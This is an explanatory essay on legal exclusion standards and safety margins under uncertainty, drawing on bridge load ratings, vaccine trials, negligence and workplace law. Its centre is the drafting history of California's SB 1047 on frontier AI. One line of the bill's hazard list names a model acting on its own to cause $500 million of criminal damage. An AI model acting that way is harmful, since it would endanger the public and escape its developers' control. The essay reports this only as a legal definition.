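# Safety margins and reasonable exclusion in law: what a developer must rule out under uncertainty

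## What a law asks when it tells a developer to rule out a hazard

An exclusion standard is a legal rule that requires someone to show, to a stated degree of confidence, that a hazard is absent or below a limit. Makers of medicines and pesticides have worked under such rules for decades. Legislators have recently begun to write them for artificial intelligence. An early version of California's 2024 bill SB 1047 called for AI developers to "reasonably exclude" hazardous capabilities with "a reasonable margin for safety". The ideas behind that wording are older than AI, and a road bridge illustrates most of them.

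### A bridge and its weight limit

The owner of an American road bridge must inspect it every two years and may have to recalculate how much weight it can carry if its condition has changed. The Federal Highway Administration's *Bridge Load Rating and Posting* (2018), a guide for local authorities, describes a county bridge with two ratings for semi-trailer trucks. It can safely carry 38 tons on a regular basis, and the most the owner may allow is 64 tons. The legal limit for the truck is 36 tons. Unlimited use at the higher rating shortens a bridge's life, according to the Texas transportation department's web page *Definition of Load Ratings*.

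Neither figure is the load at which the bridge would collapse. Engineers seldom learn that load, because the only direct way to find it is to break the bridge. Sanders, Klaiber and colleagues (1975) reported one such test in *Ultimate Load Behavior of Full-Scale Highway Truss Bridges*. A new reservoir was going to cover the site of the 1909 Hubby Bridge in Iowa, and in the summer of 1974 the team loaded one of its spans until a member snapped. Three public bodies, using the same inspection data, rated the span's trusses at between 11.4 and 12.7 tons. The first truss member broke at 66.5 tons.

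The threshold in this case is the load at which the bridge fails. The measurement is what the engineers learned from inspecting the span and doing calculations based on what they saw. The uncertainty is what they still did not know, such as the state of the metal inside a joint. The safety margin is the distance between the load they would allow and the threshold, and at the Hubby Bridge it turned out to be about 54 tons. Part of that margin came from an assumption about the looped ends of the old iron bars. Engineers could not see how well the smith had forged them, so many of them counted those joints as 40 percent effective. The bar that broke had held about 97 percent of its full calculated strength.

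A margin also covers changes in a structure's condition and use. In another of the Federal Highway Administration's examples, rust has eaten away 15 percent of one truss member at a critical point, and farmers cross the bridge at harvest with grain carts weighing over 40 tons. The engineer finds that the bridge can now carry only 85 percent of that load, and the county posts a weight limit for the carts.

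Large safety margins can also lead owners to discard usable structures. In *Nondestructive and Destructive Testing of a Reinforced Concrete Slab Bridge*, Aktan, Miller and colleagues (1992) loaded a 38-year-old Ohio bridge to failure after the authorities had retired it for age and decay. The bridge carried the equivalent of 22 of the trucks engineers use to rate bridges. The team concluded that owners were replacing many concrete slab bridges that had years of use left.

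### The six choices in an exclusion standard

Anyone who drafts an exclusion standard makes six choices, whether or not the text spells them out.

1. Which hazard. Load rating deals with collapse under heavy vehicles. A flood that washes out the foundations is a different hazard and needs a different inquiry.
2. At what threshold. This can be a breaking load, a number of extra illnesses per 100,000 people, or a description in words of what a product must not be able to do.
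3. With what confidence. No finite set of observations removes all doubt, so someone has to say how much may remain.
4. With what margin. Confidence deals with the error that the data themselves reveal, such as the play of chance in a small sample. A margin is for what the data do not capture, like the inside of a joint or next year's rust.
5. Proved by whom, and when. The bridge owner has to produce the rating, and has to revisit it as the bridge ages.
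6. With what consequence if proof fails. The owner posts a limit, or closes the bridge outright if the rating falls below 3 tons.

Laws that require a developer to rule out a hazard often leave most of the details open. The best-known example is the precautionary principle, the idea that uncertainty about a harm is no excuse for failing to prevent it. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* sets out two influential versions. The Rio Declaration of 1992 says that where damage may be serious or irreversible, lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures. The Wingspread statement of 1998 adds that the proponent of an activity should bear the burden of proof, but it describes the hazard only as harm to health or the environment. A regulator applying it would still have to set the threshold, the confidence level and the margin.

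Drafters first have to choose whether to target a hazard or a risk. A hazard is a source of possible harm. Risk combines how likely the harm is with how bad it would be, so it depends on exposure. A weak bridge is a hazard, but the risk is small if nothing heavier than a bicycle ever uses it. A developer who must rule out a hazard has to show that the dangerous property is missing or weak, while one who must keep a risk low can point instead to a fence, a weight limit or a guard. Assessing risk also requires probabilities. Decision theorists reserve the word "uncertainty" for cases where the possible outcomes are known but nobody can put meaningful, precise probabilities on them, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains. Rules aimed at hazards are attractive in those cases, but they can also forbid things that would have hurt no one.

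An exclusion standard sets the burden of proof and the standard of proof separately. The burden decides which side loses if the evidence does not settle the question. Suppose an inspection cannot establish whether a bridge can take a 36-ton truck. The truck stays off if the owner must prove the bridge safe, but it crosses if the highway authority must prove the bridge dangerous. The standard of proof is how convincing the evidence from the side with the burden must be. In most American civil cases the standard is "more likely than not", and in criminal cases it is "beyond a reasonable doubt". A legislature can put the burden on a company and still require little of it by setting a low standard.

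Finally, a threshold or margin can be a fixed numerical rule or an open standard such as "reasonable". A rule that closes any bridge rated below 3 tons is fixed, so an owner can apply it without a lawyer and a court can check it. Whoever judges the case decides what "reasonable" means, often after the harm, but the standard can be applied to situations that no drafter foresaw. Applying a numerical rule still requires judgment. At the Hubby Bridge, two of the three public bodies rated the floor beams at 7.4 and 6.7 tons. The third assumed that the timber deck did nothing to stop the beams from buckling sideways, and rated them at 2.4. Under a 3-ton rule, that assumption would have decided whether the road stayed open, although the beams in fact held about 30 tons.

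### No evidence of harm, and evidence of no harm

A company that must rule out a hazard will usually present a study that found nothing alarming, but the study's value depends on what it could have detected. *Absence of evidence is not evidence of absence* (Altman and Bland, 1995) illustrates this with a trial of two treatments for bleeding veins in the gullet. The researchers had calculated that they needed 1,800 patients but enrolled 100, which left a 5 percent chance of a statistically significant result even if the difference they cared about was real. They found no significant difference and declared the treatments equally effective, although their data were compatible with a gap in cure rates of up to 20 percentage points. *Confidence intervals illuminate absence of evidence* (Altman and Bland, 2004) criticizes the same mistake in a trial where researchers called the removal of children's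 adenoids ineffective against ear infections, although their data were compatible with an absolute reduction of 18 percent.

The remedy is to use the upper confidence bound, the highest value of the unknown quantity that is plausible given the data at a chosen confidence level. In the simplest case, a test produces no bad outcomes. If the true rate of a harm is *p*, the chance of seeing none in *n* independent trials is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5 percent gives a 95 percent upper bound on *p* of roughly 3/*n*. So 100 trials without harm are compatible with a rate of about 3 percent, and 10,000 with a rate of about 0.03 percent. The 95 percent confidence level means that, over many studies, the method would give a bound at or above the true value 95 percent of the time, not that a particular product has a 95 percent chance of being safe.

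A recent AI study shows how much uncertainty a small trial can leave. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) gave 153 people with little laboratory experience eight weeks to work through tasks that model making a virus from its genetic sequence. Half could use the internet, and the other half could also use large language models, the kind of AI system behind chatbots. The main outcome was completion of three core tasks, which four of 77 people achieved with AI and five of 76 without. The ratio of the completion rates was 0.79, with a 95 percent interval from 0.24 to 2.62, and the difference was not statistically significant.

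Whether that result satisfies a law depends on the law's threshold. A bound of 2.62 would pass if the law forbade a model that tripled a novice's chance of success, but fail if the threshold were a doubling. It would also fail if the law set the threshold at a tripling but required a margin of one fifth, because the bound would then have to be below 2.4. Hong and colleagues concluded that the models "did not substantially increase" completion, which fairly describes what they saw, but their other figures suggest some benefit. People with AI got further at 21 of the 22 steps the team tracked, and a statistical model that pooled all the tasks gave a best estimate of a 1.4-fold improvement.

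In 1998 American regulators licensed RotaShield, a vaccine against rotavirus, a common cause of severe diarrhoea in infants. Its trials had found a few cases of intussusception, in which one part of the bowel slides into the next, but no statistically significant risk. *Rotavirus vaccination and intussusception* reports that the trials were not designed to assess that harm, and that vaccination stopped within a year, after 15 reported cases. Later estimates in *Rotavirus Vaccines* put the risk at one case in every 4,670 to 9,474 vaccinated infants.

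Merck was then developing a successor, RotaTeq, and designed a trial of about 70,000 infants around this one harm. *Evaluating the safety of a rotavirus vaccine* (Heyse, Kuter and colleagues, 2008) describes the test the vaccine had to pass. The upper end of the 95 percent interval for the relative risk (the rate of intussusception with the vaccine divided by the rate with a placebo) had to be 10 or less. If the upper end was higher, Merck would enrol another 10,000 infants, up to a maximum of 100,000. The planners expected about eight cases among the first 60,000. Four cases in each group would pass, but five in the vaccine group and three in the placebo group would not, even though such a split easily arises by chance and is far from statistically significant. Merck therefore had to produce evidence against a large increase in risk, and finding no significant difference was not enough.

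The trial found similar risks in the two groups. Heyse and colleagues interpret this cautiously because no single study can prove that a risk is absent. A limit of 10 is also less generous than it looks, because the illness is so rare. *Association Between Rotavirus Vaccination and Risk of Intussusception Among Neonates and Infants* shows the scale more clearly by pooling 25 trials of several rotavirus vaccines and counting the cases within 31 days. The table lists those totals beside the AI trial. The bounds on extra events and the vaccine ratio are rough calculations from the counts, and they treat the 25 trials as one.

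| | AI trial | Rotavirus vaccine trials, pooled |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 153 | 200,594 |
| Events, exposed group | 4 of 77 | 11 of 104,647 |
| Events, comparison group | 5 of 76 | 9 of 95,947 |
| Relative risk (95% interval) | 0.79 (0.24 to 2.62) | 1.12 (0.46 to 2.70) |
| Upper bound on extra events | about 6 per 100 | about 10 per 100,000 |

The two upper bounds on relative risk are almost the same, although one data set has over a thousand times as many people in it. For rare events, the width of the interval around the relative risk depends almost entirely on the number of events. The standard error of the logarithm of the vaccine ratio is close to √(1/11 + 1/9), and the number of infants hardly affects it. In absolute terms, the vaccine estimate is about 600 times more precise. A limit of "no more than double the risk" therefore sets a developer a very different task from a limit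 of "no more than one extra case in 10,000".

Even the tighter bound did not exclude a real harm. *Assessment of risk of intussusception after pilot rollout of rotavirus vaccine* reports that once the newer vaccines were in wide use, researchers in several countries found between one and six extra cases per 100,000 infants. That is well under the 10 per 100,000 that the pooled trials could not exclude.

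### Deciding before the capability is known

A frontier AI model is one of the most capable general-purpose models of its time. Its developer trains it, at great expense, by running a learning procedure over vast amounts of text and other data. The developer doesn't program the model's abilities individually, so it finds out what the model can do largely by testing. A capability test is a set of tasks that measures how well the model, or a person using it, can do a particular thing. It may be a list of exam questions, a simulated job or a trial with human volunteers. Different kinds of test can give different results. Language models were already outperforming experts on some written biology tests when Hong and colleagues found so little difference in the laboratory.

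A test result also depends on elicitation, the effort to get a model's best performance through prompting, tools or further training. In that trial, the models gave volunteers usable instructions for growing cells but often gave them the wrong sequences and reagents for assembling DNA. A more skilled user might have got better answers from the same models. After the test, someone can also make a post-training modification, which is any change to what a finished model can do, such as fine-tuning (further training on a narrower set of examples), added tools or removed safeguards. A model that scores low may therefore lack the ability, have an ability that the test failed to elicit, or gain the ability later through modification.

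The developer is also under time pressure. The trial's laboratory work ended in August 2025, but the paper is dated February 2026, and its findings concern the models of mid-2025. A company that waited for such evidence before each release would hold back a finished product for months. If it publishes the model's weights, the numbers that make the model run, it cannot recall the copies. A law may even require proof before training starts, when there is no model to test. The developer can then only argue from smaller or older models, with a margin wide enough to allow for error in the forecast.

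## California's SB 1047 and the phrase "reasonable margin for safety"

Senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 in the California Senate on 7 February 2024. The bill applied to AI models trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, about ten times the computing power he believed the largest models of the time had used. That spring's versions required developers to consider what such a model might be able to do before they began training it. Legislators amended the bill ten times before passing it, as LegiScan's *Bill Texts* (2024) shows. The phrase "a reasonable margin for safety" remained in the bill only until June.

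### The positive safety determination

The first version, the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024), allowed a developer to make a "positive safety determination" about a model. This required the developer to "reasonably exclude the possibility" that the model had a hazardous capability or "may come close to possessing" one. The developer had to allow for "a reasonable margin for safety" and for post-training modifications. The amended version of 20 March kept this definition.

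A hazardous capability was one that someone could use to enable any of these harms:

- mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, in one incident or several related ones
- at least $500 million of damage by a model acting on its own, in a way that would be a crime if a person did it
- other threats to public safety of comparable severity

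The capability counted only if the harm would be "significantly more difficult to cause without access to a covered model", meaning a model above the computing threshold. The bill did not quantify "significantly". Read literally, it also compared the model with a world without such models, so a developer could not have argued that a rival's product already gave criminals the same help. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that supported the bill, criticized the $500 million figure because developers would struggle to assess it in early testing. The California Senate Judiciary Committee (2024) reported that criticism in its analysis for a 2 April hearing.

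The bill set the standard of proof with the phrase "reasonably exclude" but gave no confidence level. The developer had to exclude the *possibility* of a hazardous capability, which is stricter than showing that the capability was improbable. If its tests left a one-in-twenty chance that the model could help someone build a biological weapon, the capability would be improbable but still possible. "Reasonably" made the test less strict, since nobody can exclude every possibility. Together, the words probably meant that the developer had to exclude any possibility a sensible expert would take seriously.

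The phrase "may come close" lowered the threshold. A model would fail the test if it fell just short of a hazardous capability, or if it might be close to having one. A safety margin also keeps a developer away from the threshold, so the two phrases overlap, and the bill left open how they fit together. It may have required a single buffer, with the margin defining how near counts as "close". Or it may have required two, so that the developer first added a margin to its estimate of the model's capability and then had to show that even the higher figure was not close to the threshold.

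The bill supplied no scale or numbers, but an invented example shows why the number of buffers matters. Suppose a model becomes hazardous at 100 points. A new model scores 70, its developer expects fine-tuning and added tools to contribute up to 10 more, and everyone agrees that 10 points is a reasonable allowance for error in the test. The adjusted score is 90, so the model passes if there is one buffer but fails if there is a second that treats anything above 85 as "close".

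The clause's mention of post-training modifications overlapped with the definition of a hazardous capability, which already included abilities that would appear only after outside experts modified the model to demonstrate them. The clause was wider because it covered modifications by anyone for any purpose. A developer therefore had to measure what skilled testers could get the model to do, and then allow for what a customer or a thief might do with it later.

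Another part of the bill required a developer without a determination to write a testing plan that explained separately how the tests dealt with modifications by experts, the possibility of other modifications, and the margin for safety. The list did not include coming close, which slightly favours the reading with one buffer, though no court ever had to choose between the readings. The Senate committee also had doubts about the drafting. It observed that reasonableness is a common standard in negligence law, but that the word appeared in so many of the bill's definitions that the bill might be hard to interpret.

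### What a developer gained by passing

A developer that made the determination before training would have been exempt from most of the bill's duties. It would have had to certify its reasons under penalty of perjury to the Frontier Model Division, an office the bill would have created in the state's Department of Technology. Perjury means knowingly making a false statement under oath or a similar formal declaration, so an honest misjudgment would not have been a crime.

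A developer that could not make the determination could still train the model, but it first had to protect the model against theft and misuse, be able to shut it down, and adopt a written safety and security protocol. After training, it had to test the model and could try again to make the determination. If it failed again, it could release the model with reasonable safeguards, unless "an unreasonable risk" remained that someone could use the model's hazardous capabilities to cause one of the listed harms. The exclusion standard thus determined how many duties the developer owed, while permission to release the model depended on the separate rule about unreasonable risk.

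A developer could also qualify more easily by comparison. It could make the determination if its model would score lower, on all the relevant benchmarks, than either a model below the computing threshold that "manifestly lacks hazardous capabilities" or a model that already had a positive determination. The version of 16 April, the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), added that the new model must not have greater general capability than the model it relied on. This closed a gap, because benchmarks can miss what a model is good at.

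The comparison route suited companies some way behind the leaders, which could use a competitor's result instead of repeating the work. But before training, a developer could only forecast that its model would score lower. A mistaken determination about one model would also have cleared every weaker model whose developer relied on it, and some of those might still be capable enough to be hazardous.

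The March version added a rule for good-faith errors. A developer that wrongly made the determination still complied with that part of the bill if it reported the error within 30 days of finishing training and stopped operating the model until it met the other requirements. Many errors would surface later, once customers had begun to modify the model. After the 30 days, a developer had to rely on the rule about unreasonable determinations, which had been in the bill since February. A determination was unreasonable if it was inaccurate because the developer had ignored a foreseeable risk or a foreseeable weakness in its tests. A weakness was foreseeable if, by the time of release, another developer of a comparable model or one of several official bodies had identified it. The bill did not require the other developer to have published the finding.

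### The catch-22

A coalition of industry associations led by the California Chamber of Commerce argued that nobody could make the determination before training, because a developer has to train a model to test it. The coalition claimed that the bill nevertheless barred developers from training a model until they had made the determination. It said this put them in "a perpetual catch-22" and would stop them from training frontier models altogether.

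The Senate committee answered that the bill instead required a developer to "determine whether it can make" a positive safety determination. A developer that concluded it could not make one could still train under the bill's protections, and the committee expected most developers to be in that position.

The committee read the bill correctly, and the claim that the bill blocked frontier training was wrong. But if, as the committee conceded, most developers could not rule out hazardous capabilities before training, the early determination was of little use except to those that could point to a stronger model already cleared. A different clause did restrict training. It barred a developer from starting if an unreasonable risk remained that a person, or the model itself, could use the model's hazardous capabilities to cause one of the listed harms. The developer had to make that judgment before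 there was a model to examine, even if it chose to train without a determination.

### How the wording changed

The table compares the main versions. The test decided who qualified for lighter duties in the first three, then became part of the duties of every developer above the size threshold in the last two.

| Version (2024) | What the developer had to address | Standard | Safety margin in the text |
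|---|---|---|---|
| 7 February and 20 March | The model has a hazardous capability or "may come close" | "Reasonably exclude the possibility" | Yes |
| 16 April | The same | The same, but seeking the exemption is optional | Yes |
| 5 June | The model does not have a hazardous capability and "will not come close" | "Reasonable assurance" | Yes |
| 18 June, committee text | The model does not pose an unreasonable risk of a critical harm | "Reasonable assurance" | No |
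| Passed 28–29 August | Avoiding a model that poses an unreasonable risk of a critical harm | "Reasonable care" | No |

In April the drafters renamed the positive safety determination a "limited duty exemption". They also replaced "shall determine" with "may determine", so a developer that didn't want the exemption no longer had to investigate whether it qualified. The test for the exemption stayed the same. The new name was more accurate, because the old one sounded like an official finding that a model was safe, although the determination only relieved the developer of duties. The drafters also extended the penalty of perjury to the certificates that a developer filed after training and every year.

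The California Legislature's 5 June version of the bill changed the test to require a developer to "provide reasonable assurance" that its model did not have a hazardous capability and would not come close to one. Reasonable assurance is, broadly, justified confidence short of certainty, and under a new definition it did not mean "full certainty or practical certainty". This ruled out the strictest reading of the old wording, under which a developer failed the test if any possibility of such a capability remained. The definition did not explain how much less than practical certainty was enough.

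The 5 June change also gave both parts of the bill the same standard. Since February, the bill had used "reasonable assurance" for the safety protocol and "reasonably exclude" for the determination. Courts often presume that a legislature means different things by different phrases, so a judge might have concluded that the determination required more than the protocol did.

The same amendments left a flaw in the comparison route. Until then, a model could fall under the bill because it performed as well on common benchmarks as a model above the computing threshold. The drafters replaced that provision with a condition that the computing power cost more than $100 million. The comparison route still required a lower score on "all benchmarks relevant under" the rewritten definition, which no longer mentioned any benchmarks, so a developer relying on the route would have had to guess which tests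 counted.

The exemption was gone within weeks. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2024), in its analysis for a hearing on 18 June, quoted the Chamber of Commerce's catch-22 argument and agreed that the exemption put developers in an impossible position. It also objected that exempting some models entirely made little sense in a bill based on the idea that advanced models above a certain size are inherently risky. Its amendments removed the exemption and every reference to the margin for safety, including the duty to explain how tests allowed for one.

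The committee also rewrote the bill around the risk of "causing or enabling a critical harm", where earlier versions had alternated between critical harms and hazardous capabilities. It described this as simplifying the language, but the change also replaced an exemption based on hazard with a rule based on risk. A developer could therefore rely on safeguards, such as restricting who used the model, and no longer had to measure the model's distance from a threshold.

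Developers of weaker models lost the most. A company well behind the frontier could no longer claim an exemption before training, and if its model was large and expensive enough, it had to write a protocol, assess the model and certify compliance every year. It could still make an inability argument, which holds that a model is safe because it lacks the capability to cause the harm. But that argument now only supported its risk assessment, whereas before June it might have spared the company most of the work. The clause restricting training was also removed. The committee made the ban on release firmer by replacing "refrain from" with "shall not", because it worried that "refrain from" might only require a developer to try.

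The last change of standard followed pressure from a developer. The Los Angeles Times (2024) reported that Anthropic, which develops the AI model Claude, had signalled in a letter of 23 July that it could support the bill if legislators amended it. Wiener announced amendments on 15 August. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at one of the bill's sponsors, wrote in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview* that they replaced "reasonable assurance" with "reasonable care", the usual standard in negligence law, because models can behave unexpectedly and nobody can foresee every harm.

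Assurance concerns how confident a developer is entitled to be in a result, while care concerns what the developer did. The difference matters most where the science of testing is weak. A company might run every test a prudent developer would and still have little basis for confidence that its model is safe. That company would have fallen short under the June wording but could have satisfied the duty of care in the August wording. The version the California Legislature passed listed factors for judging care, such as how rigorously the developer had investigated risks and how well its protocol compared with those of developers with comparably powerful models. This comparison could have raised standards at a careless company, but it would have done less if the whole industry tested poorly.

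The bill as passed still prohibited releasing a model if there was "an unreasonable risk" that it would cause or materially enable a critical harm, however careful the developer had been. The August amendments also removed the penalty of perjury and limited the main civil penalties to violations that caused harm or an imminent threat. Instead of specifying their tests before training, developers had to record the tests and results before release, which resolved the rest of the catch-22.

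### Whether developers had to prove safety

Opponents often described the bill as a demand that companies prove their models safe. Chamber of Progress, a technology industry group, complained in spring 2024 that developers would have to guard against "every conceivable harm - and many inconceivable ones". *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill*, published by the think tank Brookings that September, lists the confidence threshold for safety and the meaning of perjury among the points that opponents had misrepresented.

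How fair the criticism was depends on the version of the bill. Until June, the burden of proof was on a developer that wanted the exemption, because it had to show that a hazardous capability was absent and lost the exemption if the evidence was inconclusive. But inconclusive evidence left the developer with extra duties and did not stop it from training the model or, in itself, from releasing it. The complaint about every conceivable harm was also an exaggeration, since the bill covered only mass casualties, damage of at least $500 million and threats of similar gravity.

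By the time Brookings published its reply, on 27 September, no part of the bill required a developer to rule out a capability. The state's Attorney General would have enforced the bill by suing, and plaintiffs in civil cases ordinarily have to prove their claims. The developer would therefore have won if the evidence about reasonable care was inconclusive. But the developer would have had to produce much of that evidence, including its protocol, its test results and, from 2026, an annual independent audit.

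### The veto

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024, objecting that it selected models by their cost and computing power. He wrote that smaller, specialized models might prove just as dangerous, and that a law aimed only at the largest could give the public a false sense of security. He also criticized the bill for ignoring whether a system operated in a high-risk setting or handled sensitive data, and for imposing strict standards on even the basic functions of a large system. His veto message did not object to the standard of care or to how the bill divided the burden of proof. He agreed with Wiener that California should not wait for a catastrophe before acting, but wanted rules based on evidence about what AI systems can do.

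The Chamber of Commerce's coalition had made a similar point in the spring, when it complained that the bill equated a model's size with its risk. The limited duty exemption had partly addressed this complaint by letting the developer of a large but harmless model avoid most of the duties. After June, those duties applied to every model above the size and cost thresholds, regardless of its test results. The exemption would not have addressed Newsom's other concern, about dangerous models too small for the bill to cover.

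## What "reasonable" requires in safety law

Most of SB 1047's key phrases were already used in other safety laws. "Reasonable care" comes from negligence law, "unreasonable risk" from the regulation of chemicals and consumer products, and "reasonable assurance" from the licensing of nuclear power plants. The bill's original wording, "reasonably exclude", was less familiar. It most closely resembles "reasonable certainty of no harm", the American test for food additives and pesticide residues.

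A risk can be unreasonable even when everyone has acted with care. The laws that use these phrases also differ in who bears the burden of proof. The table includes a stricter British version of the duty of care.

| Phrase | Where it applies | What someone must prove | Who must prove it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasonable care | Negligence claims | The defendant omitted a precaution that a prudent person would have taken | The injured party |
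| So far as is reasonably practicable | British workplace safety | Further precautions would have cost grossly more than they were worth | The employer |
| Unreasonable or significant risk | US limits on chemicals and workplace exposure | The risk is large enough to justify regulation | The regulator |
| Reasonable assurance | US nuclear licences | The plant can run without undue risk to the public | The applicant |
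| Reasonable certainty of no harm | US food additives and pesticide residues | The substance is not harmful in its expected use | The company that wants approval |

### Reasonable care and the cost of a precaution

Judges developed most of negligence law case by case, so no single text governs reasonable care. The best-known attempt to define it is *United States v. Carroll Towing Co* (1947), a decision by the Second Circuit, a federal appeals court, about a barge that sank in New York Harbor. In January 1944, two men from a tug adjusted the ropes that held the barge, the *Anna C*, to a pier. The ropes gave way soon afterwards, and the barge drifted into a tanker, whose propeller broke a hole in the barge's hull. Two nearby tugs had pumps that could have kept the barge afloat, but its attendant had gone ashore the evening before, so nobody noticed the leak, and it sank with its cargo of flour.

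The court had to decide whether the barge's owner shared the blame. Judge Learned Hand wrote that an owner's duty depends on the probability that the barge will break away (P), the gravity of the injury if it does (L), and the burden of adequate precautions (B). The owner is negligent if it omits precautions for which B is less than P × L.

Hand put no figures into the formula, but invented ones show how it works. Suppose an attendant costs $30 a day, a barge in a crowded harbor has a one-in-1,000 chance of breaking loose on any day, and the resulting loss would be $50,000. The expected loss is $50 a day, so an owner who doesn't hire an attendant is negligent. In a quiet anchorage where the chance is one in 10,000, the expected loss is $5 a day, so the owner can leave the barge unattended without being negligent.

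The *Anna C* also shows that the formula should compare the cost of a precaution with only the part of the expected loss that the precaution removes. Hand accepted that the tug's men would have ignored the attendant if he had objected to their ropes, so the attendant could not have stopped the barge from breaking loose. He could only have limited the damage by calling for pumps. If prompt pumping would have cut the loss from $50,000 to $10,000, the attendant was worth $40 a day and the owner should have paid for him. If pumping would have saved only $20,000, he was worth $20 a day, and leaving the barge unattended was reasonable even though the total expected loss was still $50 a day.

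The court held only that the owner should have had someone aboard during daylight working hours, unless that person had an excuse for being away. It left the owner to bear a third of the damage from the sinking.

The formula is much harder to use when nobody knows P. Dividing B by L gives the probability at which a precaution just pays for itself. If a safeguard costs $5 million and would prevent a $500 million loss, that probability is one in 100. A developer whose estimates range from one in 10,000 to one in 20 would calculate an expected loss between $50,000 and $25 million, and the formula doesn't specify which estimate to use. Testing may not narrow the range enough. Under the 3/*n* rule, the developer would need about 300 independent trials without a bad outcome to bring the upper confidence bound down to one in 100, and nobody can run that many trials of a possible catastrophe.

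The injured party has the burden of proof in a negligence case, so an unknown probability of harm tends to help the defendant. A defendant can lose that advantage if a prudent person would have investigated the danger before acting. Courts therefore deal with uncertainty in these cases mainly by asking whether the defendant did enough to reduce it.

### The British test of gross disproportion

British workplace law uses a similar comparison but weights it towards safety and puts the burden of proof on the employer. The leading case is the Court of Appeal's *Edwards v National Coal Board* (1949). The Coal Mines Act 1911 required a mine owner to make the roof and sides of every underground travelling road secure. An owner that failed could escape civil liability only by proving that avoiding the failure had not been "reasonably practicable".

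Lord Justice Asquith explained that "reasonably practicable" is narrower than "physically possible". The owner must weigh the risk against the money, time and trouble needed to avert it, and has a defence if the sacrifice is in "gross disproportion" to the risk. In the barge example, Hand's formula would not require a $60 precaution that removed $50 of expected loss, but the British test would, because $60 is not grossly disproportionate to $50.

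How large the difference must be is unclear, and Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), has published no formula for it. HSE believes that employers should accept a higher ratio of cost to benefit as the risk rises, although it acknowledges that no authoritative case has decided the point. It adds that giving more weight to benefits as risk increases helps to compensate for imprecise estimates, and that uncertainty is usually greatest for unlikely events with severe consequences. The gross-disproportion test therefore acts partly as a safety margin. An employer that has underestimated a risk by half may still have taken the right precautions, because the law required it to spend more than its estimate justified.

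HSE also rules out several excuses. An employer cannot argue that it is too poor to afford a precaution, because the test compares the cost with the risk, not with the employer's finances. It cannot assume that a practice is good enough because the whole industry follows it. It also cannot choose a significantly cheaper option that protects people less, unless the cost of the safer option is grossly disproportionate to the risk.

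The gross disproportion test has influential critics. In *Quantum v Baker*, a 2011 UK Supreme Court case about factory noise, a judge called it "an unjustified gloss" on a statute that requires an employer only to do what is reasonably practicable. A 2025 review of nuclear regulation recommended replacing it with a test of what is proportionate to the risk. *A proportionate approach to health safety risk*, a commentary by the law firm Burges Salmon, quotes the judge's remark in discussing that review.

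Ministers accepted the review's recommendations in principle but made a more limited specific commitment in the UK government's *Building our nuclear nation* (March 2026). They promised to define "grossly disproportionate" in legislation for the nuclear industry, where the term still has no statutory definition. They planned to consult by the summer and finish any changes by the end of the year. A definition could leave the bias towards safety in place, whereas the review's wording would reduce or remove it.

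### Unreasonable and significant risk

The Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976 allows the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to restrict a chemical that presents an "unreasonable risk". For decades the agency decided whether a risk was unreasonable by weighing the harm against the cost of preventing it. Since Congress amended the act in 2016, the EPA has had to make that decision without considering cost, which it takes into account only when choosing the restriction. Whether a risk is legally "unreasonable" can therefore depend on a comparison with cost or on the risk alone.

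The leading case on how large a risk must be concerns a different law and the phrase "significant risk". Benzene, a component of gasoline and many solvents, causes leukemia at high exposures. In 1978 the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the American workplace regulator, cut the limit for benzene in workplace air from 10 parts per million to 1. OSHA's policy for every carcinogen was to presume that no exposure was safe unless there was clear proof that it was, and to set the limit as low as was feasible. It therefore did not rely on a finding that 10 parts per million caused leukemia. This was in effect an exclusion standard, because industry would have had to prove that a level of exposure was harmless.

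The U.S. Supreme Court struck down the new limit in 1980. The Occupational Safety and Health Act authorized standards "reasonably necessary or appropriate to provide safe or healthful employment". Justice John Paul Stevens reasoned that "safe" does not mean "risk-free", so OSHA first had to find that workers faced a significant risk under the old limit. He wrote that a one-in-a-billion chance of dying of cancer from a drink of chlorinated water clearly could not be significant. But if regularly breathing gasoline vapor with 2 percent benzene had a one-in-a-thousand chance of being fatal, a reasonable person might well consider the risk significant.

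The two examples differ by a factor of a million, and Stevens left OSHA to decide where in that range a risk becomes significant. The risk from benzene may have been near the top of the range. An industry witness had estimated that existing exposures would cause at most two deaths every six years among about 30,000 workers. Over a 45-year working life, that is about one death per 2,000 workers, half the rate in Stevens's example of a significant risk. OSHA lost because it had not found that the risk was significant, and Stevens expressed no view on whether the evidence could have supported that finding. In 1987, after a new risk assessment, OSHA again adopted a limit of 1 part per million.

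Stevens placed the burden of proof on OSHA, which had to show that long-term exposure at the old limit "more likely than not" presented a significant risk. He observed that Congress had shifted this burden to industry in some laws on toxic substances but not in this one. OSHA objected that this would force it to wait for workers to die. Stevens answered that it could interpret the data using cautious assumptions, as long as reputable scientists supported them. The burden was therefore lighter than it sounds, because OSHA could choose a model that probably overstated the danger of low doses and then show that the risk was significant under that model.

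The decision is a weaker precedent than its fame suggests. Only three of the nine justices joined the part of the opinion that contains the burden of proof and the two examples. A fourth, Lewis Powell, agreed that OSHA had to find a significant risk but would also have required a standard's costs to bear a reasonable relationship to its benefits. William Rehnquist would have struck down part of the statute because Congress had not told the agency how safe was safe enough. The other four dissented. OSHA has nevertheless treated a finding of significant risk as a requirement ever since.

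### Reasonable assurance in nuclear licensing

Under the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, the government can license a nuclear plant only if the plant will provide "adequate protection to the health and safety of the public". The Nuclear Regulatory Commission and its predecessor interpreted this as requiring reasonable assurance of protection, and the Supreme Court accepted that reading in 1961. In *Nader v. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (1975), the D.C. Circuit appeals court quoted the Commission's statement that "we cannot — and do not — claim 'assurance' as an absolute".

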